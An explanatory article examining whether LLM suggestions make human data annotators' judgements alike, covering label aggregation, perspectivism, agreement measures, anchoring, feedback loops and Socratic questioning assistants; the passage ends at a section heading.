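# Does AI-Assisted Annotation Make Human Judgements Alike? The Positions, the Evidence and the Tests

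## How people label data and how AI takes part

Annotation means assigning labels to items such as texts, images or video segments, following written instructions. Researchers use the labels to train and test AI models, and to measure things in collections too large for one person to read, such as how often online comments turn abusive. Annotators may be crowdworkers hired through a platform, students, or specialists in the subject. More and more of them work with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which proposes labels or discusses them. Some researchers worry that this help leads annotators to adopt the model's interpretation and erases real differences of judgement. Others hold that well-designed help removes mistakes without changing each person's view. Judging between these positions requires knowing what a label records and what usually happens to it afterwards.

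### One review, five annotators

Suppose a research team wants to find the sarcastic reviews in a large collection of product reviews. One review reads, "Does exactly what you would expect of a nine-dollar blender." The team's instructions define sarcasm as mockery in words that are not meant literally, give a few examples, and offer two labels, "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic". Five annotators label the review without seeing one another's answers. Three choose "sarcastic", though one of them hesitates because the instructions do not cover dry understatement. The fourth thinks the reviewer is happy with a bargain and chooses "not sarcastic". The fifth thinks the review is sarcastic but clicks "not sarcastic" by mistake.

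The team takes a majority vote and records a single label for the review, "sarcastic". The dataset doesn't include the margin, so a unanimous vote would look the same. It also leaves out the hesitation, the names of the dissenters, and the fact that one dissent came from a different reading of the sentence and the other was an accident.

This is common practice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used as reference labels any that at least three of five people had chosen. But researchers choose different thresholds. *Sarc7* (2025), a dataset of sarcasm types, required three votes out of four. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes an older collection in which two votes were enough, on the assumption that some readers are better at recognising sarcasm than others. If one more annotator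 had missed the joke about the blender, the same judgements would have led to the review being labelled sincere under a majority rule and sarcastic under a two-vote rule.

Majority voting is standard partly because it is convenient. Training adjusts a model according to how wrong its predicted labels are, and the standard formula for measuring that error expects one right answer per item. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that training on the shares of annotators who chose each label would require changing one line of code. She says the convention survives because annotation platforms developed around single labels.

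### Why annotators disagree

Annotators often make slips, such as clicking the wrong label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators respond inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency probably comes from items that are hard to label. Carelessness can do more damage. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how well people and LLMs work out whether "they" is singular or plural, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, and the cost of 100 usable examples rose from a nominal $40.98 to $93.33.

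The hesitation over understatement comes instead from a gap in the instructions. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image labelling, where annotators disagree over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". It also describes an experiment in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Better wording can resolve much disagreement of this kind, but outsiders often cannot check the wording. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to audit 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers released their guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and reported annotator training for 18.7%.

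The remaining case is the annotator who heard a bargain hunter. This person understood the task and paid attention but read the sentence differently. Studies that Xu and Jurgens review connect such differences with experience and values. Community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. Demographic categories are an unreliable substitute for experience and values. Fleisig and colleagues point to work on hate speech in which race helped to predict disagreement but gender and education did not. Sirotkina separates disagreement that better design can resolve from disagreement rooted in who the annotators are, and warns that many items contain both.

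Perspectivism is the view that some disagreement between annotators reflects legitimate differences and should stay in the data. A majority vote makes sense if every item has one right label and annotators sometimes get it wrong, since independent errors tend to cancel out. Perspectivists argue that when attentive people who understand the task still disagree, there may be no single right label, and the winning label reflects whichever group is largest in the pool. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. They add that an annotator whose labels are far from the average may know the context best, for instance as a member of the community that a post is about.

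A team that keeps every minority label also keeps careless workers' misclicks. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist methods will see limited use until someone finds ways to maintain quality without discarding disagreement. One method they consider promising is to add control items that no reasonable person could dispute. Perspectivists also differ over how much disagreement to keep. In terms that Sirotkina takes from Cabitza and colleagues (2023), weak perspectivism may give some annotators more weight than others but still produces one label per item. Strong perspectivism keeps the whole label distribution, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label. The strong version suits evaluative questions, such as tone or toxicity, but it may treat noise as a point of view when applied to factual ones, such as whether a bill passed.

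A dataset that keeps a single label per item has one line for the blender review. One that keeps individual labels has five, each with an annotator's number and, ideally, some information about the person. Sirotkina's dataset records about 82,000 individual ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults, along with their demographic details. Xu and Jurgens note that few datasets with individual labels report who the annotators were. Anyone can compute the majority label from the five lines, but not the five lines from the majority label. If a model's influence turned a 3–2 split into 5–0, the majority label would stay the same, so a dataset with one label per item would not show the change.

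### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is raw pairwise agreement, the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label. Five annotators form ten pairs. On the blender review, the three "sarcastic" votes form three agreeing pairs and the two "not sarcastic" votes form one, so raw agreement is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Across a whole collection this measure overstates reliability when one label dominates, because annotators who choose the common label out of habit will agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

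alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the same five people label ten reviews, all agree that nine are not sarcastic, and split 3–2 on the blender. Of the 100 pairs of labels on the same review, 6 disagree, so observed disagreement is 0.06 and raw agreement is 94%. Chance disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 50 (3 "sarcastic" and 47 "not sarcastic") differ, which is 2 × 3 × 47 ÷ (50 × 49), or about 0.115. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.115, or about 0.48.

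The correction becomes severe when a label is rare. If only one annotator had called the blender review sarcastic, raw agreement would rise to 96% and alpha would fall to 0. If two reviews had each received one such lone vote, alpha would be slightly negative. The same thing happens in real data. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people code the same papers independently, exact agreement was 79.2% and alpha averaged 0.585 across the categories. Alpha was below zero for the annotators' nation of origin, which papers hardly ever gave. The researchers attribute this to the scarcity of positive cases rather than to substantive disagreement.

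Neither measure reflects why people agree. If the labels from the bargain-hunter reading and the wrong click both changed to "sarcastic", both measures would reach their maximum, even though the first change would remove a perspective and the second would correct an error.

### What form the help takes

Forms of AI help differ in how much of the answer is filled in before the annotator decides. Pre-annotation fills in the most. A review might already be marked "sarcastic", and an annotator who changes nothing submits the model's label. A listed suggestion appears beside the item and leaves the form blank, so the annotator still has to enter a choice. Schroeder and colleagues tested several forms of help on excerpts from community conversations. Some annotators saw a line of "Suggested tags" after the excerpt, and others saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. Another group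 saw the suggested labels highlighted in the answer form itself, which the researchers considered the strongest suggestion they tested.

A model can also give reasons with its label, for instance that praise tied to a low price mocks the product. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) used two LLMs to label 11,024 spoken utterances, and their labels conflicted on 2,884. Two PhD students in phonetics read the models' explanations and then labelled those cases, paying particular attention to tone of voice, which the models had no access to. A third annotator resolved the students' disagreements. An explanation reveals more than a label alone, so its place in this ordering is debatable. It also gives the annotator reasoning to check and reject, and in this study the two models' explanations supported opposite labels.

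An AI can act as a discussion partner without proposing any label. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) built a Socratic assistant, an LLM instructed to question an annotator's reasons. It replaces the other crowdworkers with whom the annotator might have deliberated, so no one has to wait for a group to assemble. For the blender review, such an assistant might ask which words led the annotator to read it as mockery.

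In all these arrangements, a person makes the decision. Replacing annotators is a separate practice, in which the model labels the collection and people at most check a sample. The main question is then whether the model's labels are accurate, because there is no annotator's judgement for the model to influence. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on LLM annotation in computational social science and found that a large fraction recommended automated labelling without rigorous validation, while only 8 argued against it. A project can combine the two practices. In the sarcastic-speech study, the phonetics students reviewed the utterances on which the models disagreed, but not the 8,140 on which they agreed.

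### Pre-annotation before language models

Filled-in labels are much older than LLMs. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025), in *Pre-annotation Matters*, trace research on their effects to work by Marcus and colleagues in 1993 on a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. Software made a first pass and people corrected it. Later studies mostly agreed that this saved time without harming quality. Fort and Sagot (2010) tested it on part-of-speech tagging in English (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on). They found that even a moderately accurate first pass reduced annotation time and didn't affect accuracy or inter-annotator agreement, but that it could introduce systematic errors, especially when it was rather good. Berzak and colleagues (2016) later measured a bias towards the output of whichever tool the annotators were correcting, and described it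 as anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to an answer seen first.

A study of Czech syntax by Mikulová and colleagues (2022) found that annotations were more consistent with pre-annotation than without it. Bernhard and colleagues comment that this consistency might be a sign of the tool's influence. In their own work on Alsatian dialects, they drew at random from several pre-annotations of each sentence, some by an LLM and some by conventional parsers, and gave their two annotators different ones so that no single tool could influence both in the same way. The earlier findings in favour of pre-annotation came from tasks where trained annotators can largely settle the right answer and count departures from it. Sarcasm has no comparable standard, so those findings may not apply to it.

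### How common AI-assisted labelling is

No one seems to have directly counted how many labels people now assign with an LLM's help, but researchers report a general shift towards it. In 2025, Schroeder and colleagues described LLM use in annotation as "becoming widespread". *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system, says the human role is increasingly to validate or correct the model's labels. *An LLM-Assisted Toolkit for Inspectable Multimodal Emotion Data Annotation* (2026) cites workflows in which LLMs propose labels with explanations and people check the uncertain cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) says LLMs have transformed how researchers annotate text. These remarks come from people who build, teach or study the tools, and are better evidence that LLM use is growing than of how common it is.

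Older survey data suggest that the change came late in at least one part of the field. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 practitioners in the winter of 2024–25 about active learning, in which a model picks which items people label next. Of 33 active learning projects with human annotators since 2020, two used models with a billion parameters or more.

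The closest current figures are for AI use that researchers had not planned. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had observed LLM use in their data, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific reported using LLMs for open-ended questions. Researchers troubled by the problem were more likely to answer the survey, which would inflate its figures, but much LLM use also goes undetected. Both figures are for written answers, and the rate for labels may well be lower, because choosing a label takes a click and gives a worker less reason to consult a chatbot. Even a modest rate would complicate experiments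 that compare crowdworkers with and without AI help, because researchers cannot assume that the unassisted group worked alone.

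## The case that AI help makes annotators judge alike

Homogenisation is a loss of real differences between annotators' judgements, as distinct from a loss of random error. Researchers who expect it from AI help can accept that the help also removes mistakes. Their concern is what happens when many people receive the same help, and the argument has three premises:

1. Annotators move towards the label that an LLM suggests.
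2. Many annotators see suggestions from the same LLM, so they move in the same direction.
3. Some of the disagreement that disappears came from real differences in how people read the items, so it carried information.

If all three hold, the dataset ends up with fewer perspectives than the annotators had.

### Who makes the argument

Schroeder and colleagues make this case most directly for annotation. They write that annotators who take an LLM's suggestions "homogenize" the reference labels towards the LLM's. They don't think convergence is always bad, since an LLM might apply a concept more correctly than people do. But they note that this is hard to verify in subjective tasks, and that some traditions of qualitative research seek divergent readings.

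*ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that LLM pre-annotation erodes human subjectivity. The same people labelled one set of social media comments about housing without AI help and another with LLM pre-annotation, and they agreed much more in the second round. The conclusion depends on the third premise, because agreement would also rise if the annotators had only stopped making mistakes.

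Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, make a related argument about science as a whole. They compare it to farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the field vulnerable to disease. AI could produce a "monoculture of knowing", in which scientists favour questions AI tools can answer, and a "monoculture of knowers", in which one standpoint replaces many. AI-assisted annotation mostly raises the second danger. Messeri and Crockett add that such a loss is hard for the scientists involved to notice. Scientists from similar backgrounds mistook their shared standpoint for objectivity, and the mistake became visible only after other people joined them. In an interview with Scientific American, they said that a group with many ways of thinking is more likely to spot false assumptions.

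Messeri and Crockett support this with research on teams, including evidence that cognitively diverse teams solve problems better. But team members can correct one another, whereas annotators usually work separately and have their answers combined by a vote. The research therefore supports the third premise only by analogy.

The second premise may hold even if annotators use different LLMs. Schroeder and colleagues compared labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and wrongly added labels. On 200 conversation excerpts, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had an average F1 of 0.62 with each other. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators. Noise in the human labels could explain part of the gap, and both LLMs received the same prompts. Still, a team that gave half its annotators GPT-4 and half Llama would often show both groups the same suggestion.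 Collecting many labels from LLMs doesn't fully replace human variety either. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which the spread of LLM labels only partly matched the pattern of human disagreement.

### Why annotators might follow a suggestion

Anchoring on the answer seen first is the explanation researchers cite most readily. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Participants watched the wheel spin and had no reason to think the number was informative, so anchoring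 doesn't require trust in the source.

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as people starting from the first value and adjusting it too little. That fits a rating from 0 to 100 better than a choice between "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic", which has no intermediate values. Schroeder and colleagues use "anchoring" more broadly, for a bias towards the first option a person sees, especially a plausible one. If annotators have this bias, asking for their label before showing the LLM's should help. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, adopted this order because of concerns about anchoring. But annotators who answer first might hold too tightly to their own hasty labels. Tversky and Kahneman also asked students to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 in five seconds. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it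 began with 8, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had anchored on their own first few multiplications.

Trust in automation works differently, because it depends on what the annotator believes about the source. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective or called for deliberation, and when the workload was heavy or the task grew harder. On these findings, annotators might trust an LLM less about sarcasm than about grammar, which would protect the subjective tasks where homogenisation matters most. But a difficult review at the end of a long batch would increase their trust.

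Annotators may also follow suggestions to save effort. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people under time pressure tend to approve an AI's proposals instead of checking them. The time saved can tempt research teams too, as a small trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) shows. Two annotators checked an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreed with each other and with the LLM 70–80% of the time. When the researchers hid the LLM's labels, agreement fell slightly and annotation took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing them. The time saved doesn't prove that the annotators thought less, since correcting a completed form also takes fewer clicks. Saving effort also can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment followed suggestions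 without working any faster.

Finally, annotators may adopt the LLM's definition of a concept. Schroeder and colleagues suggest this after finding that GPT-4's use of the label "Health Education & Support" barely matched that of unassisted annotators, with an F1 of 0.20. The LLM may have been using a different definition of health education. If annotators pick up that definition from its suggestions, the label will measure something else under the same name. They might then apply the new definition even to items that come with no suggestion, and asking them to think harder wouldn't undo it. This could be useful where the instructions have a gap. For instance, if the sarcasm guidelines don't cover dry understatement, annotators might learn how to label it from a few suggestions. But the research team might not know that the rule came from the LLM.

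### What copying does to the labels

A simple calculation shows how suggestions could change a dataset, whatever the reason people follow them. Suppose a share p of annotators would answer "yes" to an item without help. Each annotator copies the LLM's suggestion with probability a, regardless of his or her own view, and otherwise gives the label he or she would have given anyway. The share answering "yes" becomes:

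- a + (1 − a)p if the LLM suggests "yes"
- (1 − a)p if the LLM suggests "no"

Two annotators drawn at random from a large pool agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of the pool that answers "yes". The table gives the results when annotators copy half the time (a = 0.5).

| "Yes" share without help | LLM's suggestion | "Yes" share with help | Agreement without help | Agreement with help |
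|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | yes | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.505 |

When the LLM suggests "yes" on the 60–40 item, half the annotators copy it, but only 20% of all annotators change their label, because most of the copiers would have said "yes" anyway. The majority stays the same and looks more secure. When the LLM suggests "no", 30% change their label and the majority reverses. Agreement rises in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at agreement couldn't tell whether the LLM had strengthened the majority or reversed it.

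Agreement can also fall. On the 90–10 item, a suggestion of "no" changes the labels of 45% of annotators, more than in either of the other cases, yet agreement drops from 0.82 to about 0.51. Agreement is lower the closer the split is to 50–50, and the suggestion has moved this item close to an even split. Agreement would exceed its original level only if annotators copied the suggestion more than 89% of the time. On the 60–40 item the threshold is one third, so copying a "no" less often than that would also lower agreement.

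A better measure, the influence rate, compares what people do under opposite suggestions. It is the change in the probability of a label caused by switching the LLM's suggestion from another label to that one. Here it equals a, the difference between the two formulas above. It is 0.5 on both items in the table, although agreement rises on one and can fall on the other.

Schroeder and colleagues say that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises measures of their reliability. The 90–10 item is an exception for raw agreement, but the claim holds up better for Krippendorff's alpha across a collection. Suppose every item would split 60–40 in favour of "yes" without help. Annotators then agree no more than chance predicts, and alpha is 0. Now suppose the LLM suggests "yes" on half the items and "no" on the other half, and annotators copy it half the time. The "yes" share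 becomes 0.8 on the first half and 0.3 on the second. Average disagreement is 0.37, against 0.495 expected by chance, so alpha rises to about 0.25. The annotators appear to distinguish two kinds of item, but the distinction comes entirely from the LLM. Copying raises alpha here only because everyone sees the same suggestion for an item. If a coin toss chose each annotator's suggestion separately, every item would have a "yes" share of 0.55 and alpha would return to 0.

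In practice, people are unlikely to copy an absurd suggestion as often as a plausible one, so they would probably resist a "no" on the 90–10 item more than on the 60–40 item. That would strengthen the case for homogenisation, because the LLM would have most influence on the items where people read the text differently.

### Whether the effect could feed on itself

If an LLM's suggestions shape the labels that train and grade the next model, that model may learn the same preferences, score well against them and then suggest labels to the next group of annotators. Dietz makes this argument about LLMs that grade the output of other AI systems. She says errors compound when people approve an LLM's proposals without real scrutiny and a team trains a grader on the result. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) list "Loss of Variety of Opinion" among the ways that evaluation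 by LLMs can go wrong. They say that only independent judges from diverse backgrounds can measure the loss.

Some evidence supports the grading half of the argument. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, an LLM's measured performance rose when the reference labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. Dietz and colleagues examined a more extreme case, using search systems that research groups had entered in a 2024 evaluation. They reordered each system's results with an LLM grader called Umbrela, which improved the results according to human judges, and then graded the reordered results with Umbrela too. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels. Umbrela and the human judges also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. No annotator reviewed Umbrela's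 labels, though, so the result shows what can happen without human review.

The training half is more speculative. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) compares grading a model against its own labels to model collapse, in which a model gets worse when developers train it on its own output. Assisted annotation differs because annotators who keep their own view add outside information in every round. In the copying calculation, if the LLM suggests "no" on the 60–40 item, the "yes" share falls to 0.3 and the majority vote records "no". A new LLM that learns from that vote also suggests "no", so the share in the next round is 0.3 again. The mistake persists, but it would grow only if something else changed, such as annotators copying more often as they come to trust the tool, or adopting its definition so that fewer of them would say "yes" on their own.

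Keeping the full label distribution could let the error fade. If the new LLM learned the 30–70 split and suggested "yes" to 30% of annotators, the "yes" share would rise to 0.45, then to 0.525, and eventually return to 0.6. The error would not fade if the tool showed everyone its most likely label, because it would still suggest "no" to all of them.

Researchers don't yet know whether any of this happens with real annotators. Schroeder and colleagues measured one round of assistance and didn't train a new model on the labels. In a fuller test, researchers would train one model on assisted labels and another on labels from people working alone, have each model assist new annotators, and repeat the process several times. They would also need a group without AI help in each round to tell whether the LLM's influence was growing or the annotators' own views had changed.

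## The case that annotators can keep their own view

A label can change without the annotator's view changing, as when someone corrects a wrong click. Researchers who defend AI-assisted annotation can therefore accept that it changes labels. They care about whether judgements are independent, meaning that the annotator would have chosen the same label had the model favoured a different one. There are four arguments that AI help can leave judgements independent, or at least no less independent than before. They rest on different assumptions, so one can fail even if the others hold.

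### Some convergence is correction

If unaided labels contain slips and misread instructions, removing them makes annotators agree more without erasing anyone's view. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured this without showing annotators any model's labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's reasons, with names removed, and marked the ones that made sense.

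In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second was that it could be as much as $5. One annotator called the second statement true, giving the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but rejected this on review. Annotators did not stand by 221 of their 1,933 reasons. Removing the labels that rested on those reasons raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50, but lowered the average number of different labels per item only from 1.76 to 1.50.

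Careless reading may explain some of the errors. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of people choosing between two responses, found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed. But annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses, which suggests indecision rather than haste.

The trouble with this argument is that a suggested label reaches annotators who hold a different view as well as those who have made a slip. Even when annotators correct themselves, they can abandon a view rather than fix a slip. Another annotator had called the statement about the $5 newspaper false because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. This annotator later withdrew the label, although two of the other three found the reason sensible. All four had read one another's reasons by then, so the annotator may have given up a defensible view.

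*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gives evidence that annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. It examined posts whose annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlighted words overlapped by 0.586 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.568 when two annotators chose the same label. People who disagreed had apparently noticed much the same words but differed on whether those words made the post hateful. The dataset had no demographic details, so the study couldn't show whether cultural background or personal interpretation explained the disagreement.

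Calling a change a correction also requires a trustworthy standard. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect image classifier. Measured against the labels in a public repository, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. But the classifier had learned from the same repository's labels, so a student who copied a classifier mistake that also appeared in the labels would be scored as correct. The researchers then had one radiologist and two trainees grade the images independently. This panel considered 23 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was not statistically significant. The panel members often disagreed among themselves, so their grades aren't a secure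 standard either.

If AI help mainly corrects errors, annotators should drop the labels they would reject on a second look and keep the rest, even when the model suggests a different label. The homogenisation view predicts that they will also give up labels they would still choose on a second look.

### A model can supply readings people miss

Annotators sometimes leave out a label because it didn't occur to them, especially when the list is long. FrameNet is a database of "frames", the typical scenes that words bring to mind, and its Brazilian version contains 1,429 of them. In the phrase "children who started going to school this year", the school can be the place the children travel to or the activity they have begun. An annotator who thought only of the journey might recognise the second reading once a model proposed it. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized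 Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 80.91 distinct frames per document with pre-annotation and 67.91 without it.

An LLM might also suggest readings that no one in the pool would think of. *EVADE* (2025) cites a study in which LLMs wrote explanations for labels that people had chosen. These explanations were about as useful as human ones for approximating the spread of human judgements. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that LLMs can estimate a group's average view better than people outside the group can, particularly when the group is broad or the team can afford few annotators. It also argues that human annotators are indispensable for specific, close-knit groups, whose lived experience is most informative, and for groups so rare that an LLM has little to go on except stereotypes. LLMs may therefore help least with small groups like these,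 whose views perspectivists worry most about losing.

A more basic problem is that a model can broaden each person's answer while making everyone's answers the same. Suppose three annotators can give the blender review any number of labels. Working alone, one chooses "sarcasm", one "complaint" and one "praise for value". A model then suggests "sarcasm" and "complaint", and all three accept both in place of their own label. Each annotator now gives two labels instead of one, but "praise for value" has disappeared and the three no longer differ. The FrameNet result can't rule this out, because the researchers counted frames within documents and didn't compare different people's labels for the same sentence.

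The model's list of readings may also be narrower than it looks. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), LLMs labelled texts while role-playing particular annotators. Their labels tended to converge on features of the models' training text, which the paper presents as a sign of divergence from human perspectives.

This argument predicts that several people labelling the same item will use more labels between them with AI help than without, and that different people will take up different readings. The homogenisation view predicts that they will cluster on the model's choices. A wider spread alone wouldn't show which view is right, because copying can also widen the spread. In the earlier copying calculation, a suggestion of "no" on the 90–10 item moved people to the minority label. Researchers would also need to check whether annotators'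 choices changed when the model put a different reading first.

### A question gives the annotator nothing to copy

Khadar and colleagues designed their Socratic assistant to ask questions without suggesting a label, so that annotators would have none to copy. The assistant also spares annotators the social pressure that makes some people hold back in group discussions. The researchers preferred questions to having the assistant argue for an opposing view, as in a debate, because questions make annotators think of the alternative themselves.

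The annotator first reads the item and chooses a label alone. The assistant then asks which parts of the text support the label and why, and probes for gaps. The researchers instructed it to be impartial because they recognised that such questioning can seem forceful or manipulative. They also barred it from using outside knowledge, which could give away the answer. For example, if the task was to decide whether a sentence says that someone lived in a certain city, the model could draw on something like a Wikipedia article instead of the sentence. After the discussion, the annotator can keep the label, change it or choose "Not Sure". The researchers didn't offer "Not Sure" for the first label because they wanted annotators to commit to a position they could then examine.

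Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, argue more broadly for LLMs that help people reason instead of persuading them. They prompted LLMs to play four characters: one questions the user's starting beliefs, one rebuts arguments, one offers alternatives and one points out fallacies. Their design is less strict than the Socratic one, since a user can copy an alternative that a character offers. The paper illustrates the idea with conversations about a child who wants a new smartphone, but doesn't test whether the characters improve anyone's reasoning.

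Questions can still reveal which label the model would give. The Socratic assistant is instructed to ask for a revised claim if it finds inconsistencies, and to encourage the annotator to confirm the label if the reasoning is sound. When there are only two labels, a request to revise one points to the other. An assistant that quickly accepted "sarcastic" but kept questioning "not sarcastic" would steer annotators without proposing a label. Khadar and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant occasionally did tell an annotator which label was more accurate.

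They also warn that if a team had the assistant question annotators only when their labels differed from the others, people with minority views would have to defend themselves more often and would earn less for their time. The researchers suggest giving every annotator the same chance of being questioned, or paying for the extra work.

If questioning works as its designers intend, the changes annotators make should be unrelated to the label the model would have chosen. The homogenisation view predicts that annotators will move towards that label, though perhaps less than they would if the model suggested labels.

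### Unassisted labels are not independent either

The homogenisation view compares assisted labels with the labels people would give on their own, but other influences shape unassisted labels too. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, 2020) spent several weeks at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners. Clients turned their needs into instructions, and annotators largely came to see the resulting categories as natural. The researchers concluded that the interests of clients and managers profoundly shaped the labels, whereas earlier work had mostly attributed bias to individual annotators.

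Instructions, pay and undisclosed LLM use can all influence annotations. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that annotators often carried patterns from the instructions' examples into the data. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites research finding that the distribution of emotion labels depended on whose perspective the guidelines told annotators to take. A crowdworker who earns a fixed sum per item has a reason to settle for the first plausible label. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers in one study used LLMs for writing tasks.

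People's labels also change with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify persuasion techniques in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, worked on about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. On average, 65% of the technique labels stayed the same, so a changed label isn't by itself evidence of AI influence. Agreement between annotators hardly changed, with alpha moving from 0.319 to 0.327, so practice would be a weak explanation for a large rise in agreement after a team introduced AI help.

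Someone worried about homogenisation can accept all this and still object to adding another influence. Guidelines express what a team wants to measure, and outsiders can examine published guidelines. An LLM suggests an answer for a particular item, and that answer may follow a definition the team never chose. Different teams write different guidelines, while the same few LLMs can assist many teams. Guidelines might therefore make labels alike within each project, and LLMs might make them alike across projects too.

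To show that AI help is an ordinary influence on annotators, researchers would have to find that switching the LLM's suggestion changes labels no more than a typical change in guidelines or training does. The homogenisation view predicts a larger effect that is similar across projects using the same model.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree on four questions that experiments could help to answer:

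1. **How far do suggestions move labels?** *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a project on hate speech, reports that annotators agreed about as much with a model's hints (0.59 after correcting for chance) as without them (0.57). It concludes that the hints had little influence. But, as in the copying calculation, a majority can reverse while agreement barely changes. The same annotators had also worked with the hints before, so they may have kept using what they had learned from them.

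2. **What was the disagreement that disappeared?** Both sides can expect agreement to rise, but one expects the loss of errors and the other the loss of views. *JABER* (2026) warns that quality checks can mistake a shared bias for strong evidence that a label is correct. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a test of whether an LLM can stand in for an annotator, acknowledges that its standard version would accept an LLM that raised agreement by removing variation a study wanted to keep.

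3. **Does questioning avoid influence?** An assistant may never name a label and still change people's answers through what it chooses to question and when it approves. The dispute is over whether better instructions can prevent this, or whether any useful question gives something away.

4. **Are AI discussion partners neutral?** A partner is neutral if it moves people towards no particular answer, whatever it says about itself. It could change many labels and remain neutral, provided the changes didn't favour one side. Musi and colleagues argue that LLMs tend to repeat ideas that are popular in their training data. Khadar and colleagues likewise expect LLMs to favour majority perspectives, and recommend keeping some discussion between people, who may raise views that an LLM would leave out.

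## What annotators do when shown a suggested label

Four experiments have tested whether suggestions change annotators' labels by comparing the labels people choose with and without them. Researchers concluded that suggestions made labels more alike in the experiments on community conversations and housing comments, but that annotators largely kept their own judgement in those on television news and ambiguous video. Some of the disagreement comes from how each experiment made this comparison.

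### Crowdworkers labelling community conversations

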